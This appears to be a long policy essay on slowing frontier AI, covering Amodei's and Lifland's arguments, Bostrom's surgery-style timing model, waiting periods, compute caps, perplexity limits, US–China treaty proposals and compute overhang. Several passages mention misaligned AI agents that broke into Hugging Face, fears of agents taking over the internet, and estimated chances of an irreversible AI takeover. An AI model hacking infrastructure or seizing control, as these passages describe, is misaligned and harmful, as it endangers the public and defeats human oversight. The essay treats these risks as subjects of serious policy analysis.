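In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He thought that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

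He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks the need is urgent, fearing that in six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet.

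This is a good argument about alignment research. Paul Christiano's more ambitious methods, for example, had to wait for much larger models. But the argument is much weaker for law and diplomacy. People who wanted restraint earlier reply that institutions and agreements take years to build, so work on them has to start long before anyone needs them.

Amodei's comparison with Treebeard supports this reply. If legislatures are that slow, a year gained in 2023 would have been about as useful to them as a year gained now, provided that AI companies did not later speed up to make up for the delay. In July 2026, more than three years after the open letter, employees of AI companies were still asking for the basic tools that would let the companies slow down together.

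Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about the present. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed set on racing regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

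Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time alignment needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. In his view, Amodei's year or two would be useful but not enough.

A pause in 2023 might still not have worked. Six months is too short to negotiate a treaty, and the politics of the time might have produced something worse than the letter asked for. *We're not ready*, from the earlier debate about pausing, warned that campaigners might win a ban on large training runs in some countries while researchers elsewhere carried on and everyone kept improving algorithms and making chips. The bigger missed opportunity was probably that governments didn't start on inspection methods and draft agreements in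 2023, which they could have done without a pause.

### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed holding back dangerous technologies, has made the most detailed argument against a long delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

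His simplest model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

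(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

Few people would limit themselves to launching AI now or never if they could wait a while. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that cuts the launch risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5% a year. This table uses his formula to show how long to wait.

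| Yearly cut in launch risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch after any wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 20 years | 54% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly falls at all, people die while they wait and gain little safety. The last column shows the level of risk at which people should stop waiting. When research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, that level is a 19% chance that the launch kills everyone.

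Bostrom tries several refinements, none of which changes the overall pattern much. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because a very long life is then worth less to them. If they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now, they should wait less. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer.

Bostrom's later models let the speed of safety research vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he assumes moderate progress. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as the easier problems run out. In most of his examples, it is best to pause for a few months or years at this point, before full deployment. He sums up the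 advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because it can even be worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach AGI sooner.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

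Bostrom and Amodei agree that researchers learn more from stronger models, but Bostrom's plan depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that Anthropic may have less than a month's lead to use for a pause, much shorter than most of the pauses in Bostrom's examples. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander also wants safety-minded companies to prepare to use their joint lead at the last moment, when they can do alignment research with models close to superintelligence. But he sees this as a dangerous fallback in case people can't get a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades.

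A longer pause at the end would need laws or agreements that take years to put in place, and hurrying through the earlier stage leaves less time to do that. Bostrom leaves this out of his calculations by assuming that people can freely choose how long the pause lasts, though he acknowledges that nobody has that much control in reality.

### A simplified rule for waiting

A simplified version of Bostrom's model gives a rule for deciding whether to wait one more year. Let m be the share of people who die each year, p the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and q the same chance a year from now. A person who launches now survives with probability 1 − p. A person who waits has to survive the year and then the launch, so waiting is better when

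(1 − m) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

This rearranges to

p − q > m × (1 − q)

The left side is the fall in risk over the year. If that fall is small, q is close to p, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about m(1 − p) each year.

If m is 1% and p is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 0.8 percentage points a year. In a population of 8 billion, 80 million people die during a year of waiting, and 64 million of them would have survived a launch. Cutting the risk of killing all 8 billion by 0.8 points saves 64 million people on average, which exactly offsets that loss.

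The table shows how far the risk has to fall in a year, in percentage points, for other values.

| Yearly death rate | Launch risk 5% | Launch risk 20% | Launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2.5% | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The more dangerous the launch, the smaller the yearly improvement needed to justify waiting, because fewer of the people who die during the wait would have survived the launch.

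The death rate makes a large difference. Bostrom uses a constant annual rate of 2.5%, at which people would live another 40 years on average. Carlsmith suspects this is too high and uses 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to almost the same rate as Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's rate is better for a delay of a year or two, but it would be too low for a delay of several decades, because the world has many young people whose risk of death is low now but will rise as they age.

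Suppose Amodei's extra two years reduced the launch risk from 20% to 10%. The risk would fall by five percentage points a year, enough to justify waiting at any of these death rates. But nobody can measure the risk precisely. Bostrom assumes that safety tests will usually be unable to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, let alone detect a change of 0.8 points. The rule is therefore more useful when a rough estimate of safety progress is far below or far above the rate needed to justify waiting.

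It also leaves a lot out:

- It looks only one year ahead. If the risk stays at 20% for two years and then drops to 5% in the third, the rule says to launch immediately, although a three-year wait would raise each person's chance of survival from 80% to about 92%, at a death rate of 1%.
- It assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch, so nobody else launches during the wait.
- It ignores harm from the pause itself, and any new danger from the AI that people already have.
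- It gives no value to the year people live while they wait, or to differences in the quality of life before and after the launch.
- It ignores everyone who is not yet born.

### Whose lives count?

The main objection to Bostrom's paper concerns the last of these omissions. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking that a philosopher known for emphasising the far future counts only people alive today. He suspects that this restriction lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as just a calculation. This is harsh, since Bostrom mentions existing people in his subtitle and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But Häggström also says the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares, and a minister may hear that a 97% risk is tolerable without ever hearing about the restriction.

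Häggström also argues that existing people don't want what the models assume they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care whether humanity continues after they die. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out because the old and the young care about each other. His argument leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet. Carlsmith adds that if the models described people's interests correctly, almost everyone should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and clearly they aren't.

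A patient normally has to consent to risky surgery, but in Bostrom's comparison a small group of people would decide to operate on everybody else. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but his own analysis makes it important. He finds that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date can suit them all.

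An average also ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom says the launch risk can also be read as the share of humanity that would die. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise. Long life might also reach only some of the survivors. If one person in ten got the treatment and everyone else lived as before, the average would be 176 years and the highest tolerable risk would be 77%, although nine people in ten would take that risk without any chance of a longer life.

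People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if they became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years to launch it with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause at today's rate of ageing. He treats this as a variation on his model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Humanity's survival then matters most, so m in the rule becomes the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% launch risk by at least 0.08 percentage points a year, a tenth of the 0.8 points in the earlier example.

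Suppose again that safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait rises from nine years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 29 years. These waits are probably too long, because they are calculated as if research could keep cutting the risk at the same rate for decades. Bostrom expects progress to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems. Carlsmith concludes more cautiously that, if people could coordinate well, a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, and perhaps a much longer one.

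In Bostrom's model, even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about their own life expectancy should wait eight months. Someone willing to give up 10% of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

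But some risk is still worth taking, even for the sake of future generations. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would accept only a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. When the launch risk is down to 1% and still falling by a tenth each year, waiting another year removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is about the risk Carlsmith estimates humanity faces from other catastrophes during that year.

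## How much time would the current proposals to slow AI buy?

The measures now proposed within the United States would probably buy less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Forecasters' estimates range from two or three days to about a year. An international agreement might buy a decade, but its advocates admit the political will for one doesn't exist yet.

The estimates refer to different milestones, and a given measure usually delays later milestones more than earlier ones. Most forecasters use the AI Futures Project's terms. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Next comes AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and could do nearly all white-collar work, followed by superintelligence.

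### Postponing a training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Lifland estimates that the training delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is this small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. A run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then, so it should produce a better model than one that started in November.

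An outsider with access to the company's systems could check a delay like this fairly easily, because a large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But a company could probably evade a rule against new runs by training an existing model further.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required gap between finishing a new frontier model and using it to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to set an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. He aims to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement.

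Such a rule needs a start date that a company cannot falsify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash of each version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it changes if any parameter does. The auditor can later confirm which version a company is using without seeing the parameters. Until the wait is over, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The required wait might be ten days at first and later rise to 90.

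A company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, each too small to count as a new model. annawang would prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company could keep training a model during the wait. If the rule also banned this training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

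It is harder to check what people do with a model during the wait. Amodei's rule would forbid using the model to improve future frontier models but allow other work, so an auditor would have to decide which projects break the rule. The ban annawang proposes, on everything except safety testing, is simpler to enforce, though a company could still pass off some research as testing.

Even a perfectly enforced wait buys less time than one might expect, because the previous model continues the research during the wait. Suppose each new model takes 300 units of research to develop, and successive models do 1, 2 and 3 units a day. Without a wait, three generations take 300, 150 and 100 days, or 550 days in total.

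Now add a 60-day wait. While the company waits to use its first new model, the old one does 60 units of research. The new model does the other 240 in 120 days, so this generation takes 180 days, 30 more than before. During the next wait the working model is twice as fast and does 120 units. Its successor does the remaining 180 in 60 days, so this generation takes 120 days, 20 more than before. The three generations now take 600 days. As long as the older model doesn't finish the job first, each wait delays the next generation by

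wait × (1 − old model's speed / new model's speed)

The table shows how many days each generation takes with different waits.

| Wait | First new model | Second | Third | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 | 100 | 550 | 0 |
| 14 days | 300 | 157 | 105 | 562 | 12 |
| 60 days | 300 | 180 | 120 | 600 | 50 |
| 270 days | 300 | 285 | 150 | 735 | 185 |

The last row is close to a rule the AI Futures Project suggested, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the example, the company finishes its third new model before it may use the second one.

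A waiting period causes a longer delay when each model is much faster than the last. If each were ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay each generation by 54 days. Waiting periods therefore add the most time when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when people who fear recursive self-improvement most want a delay. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow anything.

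Lifland assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a company's models, an assumption he calls generous. The wait would then delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout.

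Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the delay of a year or two that he hopes for. By their figures, each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay under the shorter wait and 2.1 under the longer one. Even if that ratio fell no further, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

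### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute would buy more time because it slows the research itself, whichever model does it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Under the proposal, the company would cut the compute it spends on improving capabilities to about 19%, raise the share for serving customers to 51% and put more into safety. Companies may accept this more readily than switching chips off, because they can sell the extra service.

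Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect once AI does the research) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

To enforce the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, how long it ran, and whether its results feed into training. The company would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, then publish each category's share. An independent auditor would check the figures.

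The sorting is the weakest part. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they have no precise definition. A company could also have an outside firm generate training data and sell it back, or train on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce the bans.

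The group's cleverer answer to disguised capabilities research is to make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then be paying for improvements its competitors could use for free. But researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work, which would make the safety research less useful.

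A cap set as a percentage of compute also allows more research as a company's total compute grows. If a company cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% while its total compute tripled every year, the amount of compute used for that research would return to its original level in about 16 months.

### Limits on pretraining loss and on risk

OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested limiting how well models predict text. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI.

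Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a better model has a lower value of both. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. At 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

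A company can make these numbers look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Anybody would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. An auditor would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even an honest company might make the measure hard to interpret by changing how it splits text into pieces or what it trains the model to predict. Pachocki did not say who would settle disputes about the measurements.

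The limit would also not cover later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. That AI could then probably build something smarter despite the limit. They still support the proposal because it would give developers a shared standard they could extend later.

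All these measures limit an input to AI or something easy to measure, rather than the harm people worry about. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project considered limiting risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum of, say, 1% a month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down.

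That limit is very loose. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. By comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group chose that limit because it thought the United States could reduce the risk from 75% to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

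Nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably, and companies would pressure assessors to give low estimates. By December, Lifland preferred compute caps to rules that block a model when its safety has not kept up with its capabilities.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The table collects the estimates, all of which come from the AI Futures Project's forecasters or from other people using its model.

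| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
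| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The model simulates AI progress many times, with different assumptions about uncertain quantities. In each simulation, AI gradually takes over programming and then the choice of which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call research taste. As AI improves, it finds further improvements faster. Forecasters estimate a measure's effect by comparing simulations with and without it.

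The model's forecasts have changed a lot. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. Then in November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

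Other forecasters get quite different dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, which a company can test fairly quickly. The other is judging whether a better score makes a model more useful in the real world, which takes longer to find out. If AI improves at both equally fast, it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it improves at the second much more slowly, that date moves to February 2029. Changing this assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any measure in the table does.

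An error in the date does not necessarily mean an equal error in the delay, because the forecasters compare two simulations that contain the same mistake. But an error about how much each new model speeds up research would greatly affect the estimates for waiting periods, as the worked example shows. The estimates are probably more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting the number of days each would add, since only a very large error would make a six-week training delay as effective as a compute cap.

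The AI Futures Project finds that a fixed compute cap slows progress most at lower levels of capability, while a rule about the age of models slows it more at higher levels. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn more from stronger models, a short delay late in AI development could be more useful than a longer one now.

### What an international agreement could add

Competition with China limits how long the United States can keep up any of these measures alone. Chinese models are perhaps four to eight months behind, but the AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped and gave Chinese developers nothing new to learn from. The group concludes that slowing AI in the United States can gain at most a year or so unless China slows down too.

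In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States halted alone, another country would catch up in only about six months. If China halted too, they think this would take perhaps a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence.

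Their draft treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Many companies already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

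A fixed compute limit weakens as methods improve. If researchers found ways to cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, then after about 15 months a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Intelligence agencies would track down existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how they are used. The treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. A country that defied it would face sanctions, and members could disrupt its work if necessary.

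Scher and colleagues think their treaty could hold off superintelligence for decades if necessary. They accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that secrets could leak through inspections.

The AI Futures Project's main proposal, Plan A, would slow AI without stopping it for so long. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project thinks people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it. In *AI 2040*, the project's scenario describing the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Those ten years are what the project hopes the plan would achieve, so they are not comparable with the estimates in the table.

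*A short summary of AI 2040* proposes that both countries declare their data centres and stop all new training while they negotiate. When training resumes, companies would have to publish their methods and let outsiders use their models, though not download them. Each country could then see what the other is doing and object to it. The paper recommends this over a long halt, arguing that any treaty will probably collapse eventually and that alignment research should be well advanced by then.

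A collapse would leave both countries with many unused chips, a compute overhang that would let them race ahead. Under Plan A, each country would therefore build its new data centres where its rival could easily put them out of action. China would build its data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are right, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

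Somebody could still discover a way to build dangerous AI with few chips. In a discussion of the plan, one reader argued that publishing all AI research would spread such a method everywhere, and that governments should restrict what researchers tell one another. A co-author replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew about a very efficient method, each could secretly use it. The possibility of such a method is also a serious problem for the MIRI treaty, because neither plan can rely on counting chips if a dangerous model needs only a few.

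### Stopping a release and slowing research

The U.S. government has shown that it can stop a release. The Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The government's limits on GPT-5.6 lasted until OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

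Neither action limited research. A withdrawal could even speed it up for a while by freeing the chips that had been serving customers. A compute cap would instead move chips from research to serving customers.

Research is also harder for a government to control. Officials can see when a company puts a model on sale, but they may not know that a training run has begun. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they suit a product sold abroad much better than an experiment inside an American data centre.

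The AI Futures Project believes the government could already order companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on its proposal points out that no federal law mentions limits on research compute or training runs. The president's emergency economic powers might not be enough, since the Supreme Court has ruled that they do not cover peacetime tariffs. The reader expects a new law and its rules to take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress can act within days in an emergency, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not want to wait for an emergency, even though one might well produce a law quickly.

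Amodei wants Congress to let the government block companies from training and using models internally, as well as from releasing them. The White House seems unlikely to support anything so strong. In early November President Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

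A milder kind of pacing may have a better chance. IFP, a think tank, proposes that the government first decide which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous. If a company started doing such research, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into spreading existing AI or making further research safer. IFP says AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so the policy might buy little time.

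Contacts with China are at an early stage too. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either builds. IFP wants American officials to use their existing talks with China to prepare ways for the two countries to check on each other's AI development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that an agreement's political chances can depend on such checks.

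American voters have been more willing than the White House to restrict the industry. On 3 November, they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

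The votes could slow AI if they made compute scarce, but developers can build elsewhere and existing data centres will keep running. IFP warns that a broad ban on new data centres would hold back useful applications of AI as well as research. Such a ban would also leave each company to decide what to cut, and a company afraid of falling behind might cut service to customers before research.

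## When does slowing AI make matters worse?

Some restrictions could make AI more dangerous when it arrives. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She contrasted campaigners' ideal pause with the one governments were likely to pass, which she expected to omit many countries, leave chips unrestricted and end abruptly.

### Compute overhang

If a government stops companies from training larger models but lets them keep buying chips, unused computing power builds up, which is called a compute overhang. When the restriction ends, companies can use all of it at once.

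Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute available for training grows at the same rate, the first training run after a one-year halt could be about 2.5 times as large as the last one before it. Methods also improve, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, one unit of compute can do what took about 2.8 units a year earlier. With both gains, the first run after the halt could achieve what would have taken about seven times the compute of the last run before it using the older methods.

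Without a halt, companies would also have made sevenfold progress that year, but in several steps. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the objection that such a pause "simply replaces gradual progress with sudden progress". Belrose thinks the steps matter because developers learn from each model how to make the next one safer, which is much the same reason OpenAI favours iterative deployment. Developers can also use a well-tested model to help align one that is only a little more capable. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden leaps.

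The size of the leap and the time gained depend on what continues during the halt. The table applies the rates above to a one-year halt on large training runs, assuming that progress then returns to its normal speed.

| What continues during the halt | Jump when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and better methods, both at full speed | 7.1-fold | None |
| Chip purchases at full speed, methods at half speed | 4.2-fold | 3 months |
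| Chip purchases only | 2.5-fold | 6 months |
| Neither | None | 12 months |

The first row is the worst case, with a large jump and no time gained. A halt on large runs alone might come fairly close to it, because final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research compute, according to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*. Researchers could continue smaller experiments, but they couldn't test their new methods at full scale until the halt ended, and those tests take time. felipecalerof also expects companies to recover only part of the lost ground. The jump happens only once, because after companies have used up the backlog, they can advance only as fast as new chips and ideas arrive.

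A short halt can do harm if it comes too early. felipecalerof describes a critical window shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when people can do the most useful work on it. Suppose AI would normally take a year to pass through that window. If a halt ends just before the window opens, and the backlog it created makes progress one and a half times as fast, AI passes through in eight months. People gain time earlier, when they know less about the danger, but lose four of the most useful months. A slowdown that lasts through the window avoids this. That is one reason felipecalerof prefers limits that tighten gradually until they become a complete halt. Another is that companies use up some of the backlog along the way.

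Lifting a halt in stages would still leave effective compute growing faster than usual. If a government let companies work through a fourfold backlog over a year while chips and methods kept improving at their usual pace, effective compute would double about five times that year instead of three. Belrose doubts that governments would lift a halt even this gradually, because she expects countries outside the pause to catch up and create pressure to end it quickly.

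In a very long halt, the overhang makes the rule harder to enforce. Belrose calculates that if the computing power a given sum can buy keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. More people can then afford a forbidden training run, and each has more to gain from it. Governments could restrict chips as well as training, but Belrose thinks this is much harder politically, since consumer electronics and scientific computing use similar chips, and felipecalerof warns that stopping new chip factories would be very expensive. Even without a stop to chip production, the jump would be smaller if AI companies bought the specialised chips for large data centres more slowly.

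Belrose also expected safety research to stall during a pause, because researchers would have had only GPT-4 or weaker models to work on, and she thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as it could be. She compared this with the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and produced theories that mostly turned out to be of little use. I find this argument much less convincing now than in 2023, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could keep researchers busy for a long time without a stronger model.

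### Handing the lead to somebody less careful

The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, as Alexander notes in the same summary. If others ignore it, the careful companies fall behind and their caution has less effect.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) adds that precautions are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent of the sponsor. The argument fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger.

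How much harm a pause does depends on the size of that lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival moving at the same speed. After a three-month halt, the leader is still three months ahead. After a year-long halt, the rival is six months ahead, and the outcome then depends on how careful the rival is.

Belrose expected a pause in some Western countries to strengthen rivals as well as give them time. She predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and that other governments would spend more on AI to take advantage of the pause. Some laboratories might stay in the paused countries and secretly rent computing power abroad. These predictions are untested because nobody has tried such a pause.

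The reactions to Amodei's September 2026 essay suggest who would join a voluntary agreement. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported pacing and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. A voluntary agreement might therefore have slowed Anthropic and OpenAI but not Meta, whereas an American law could have bound all three.

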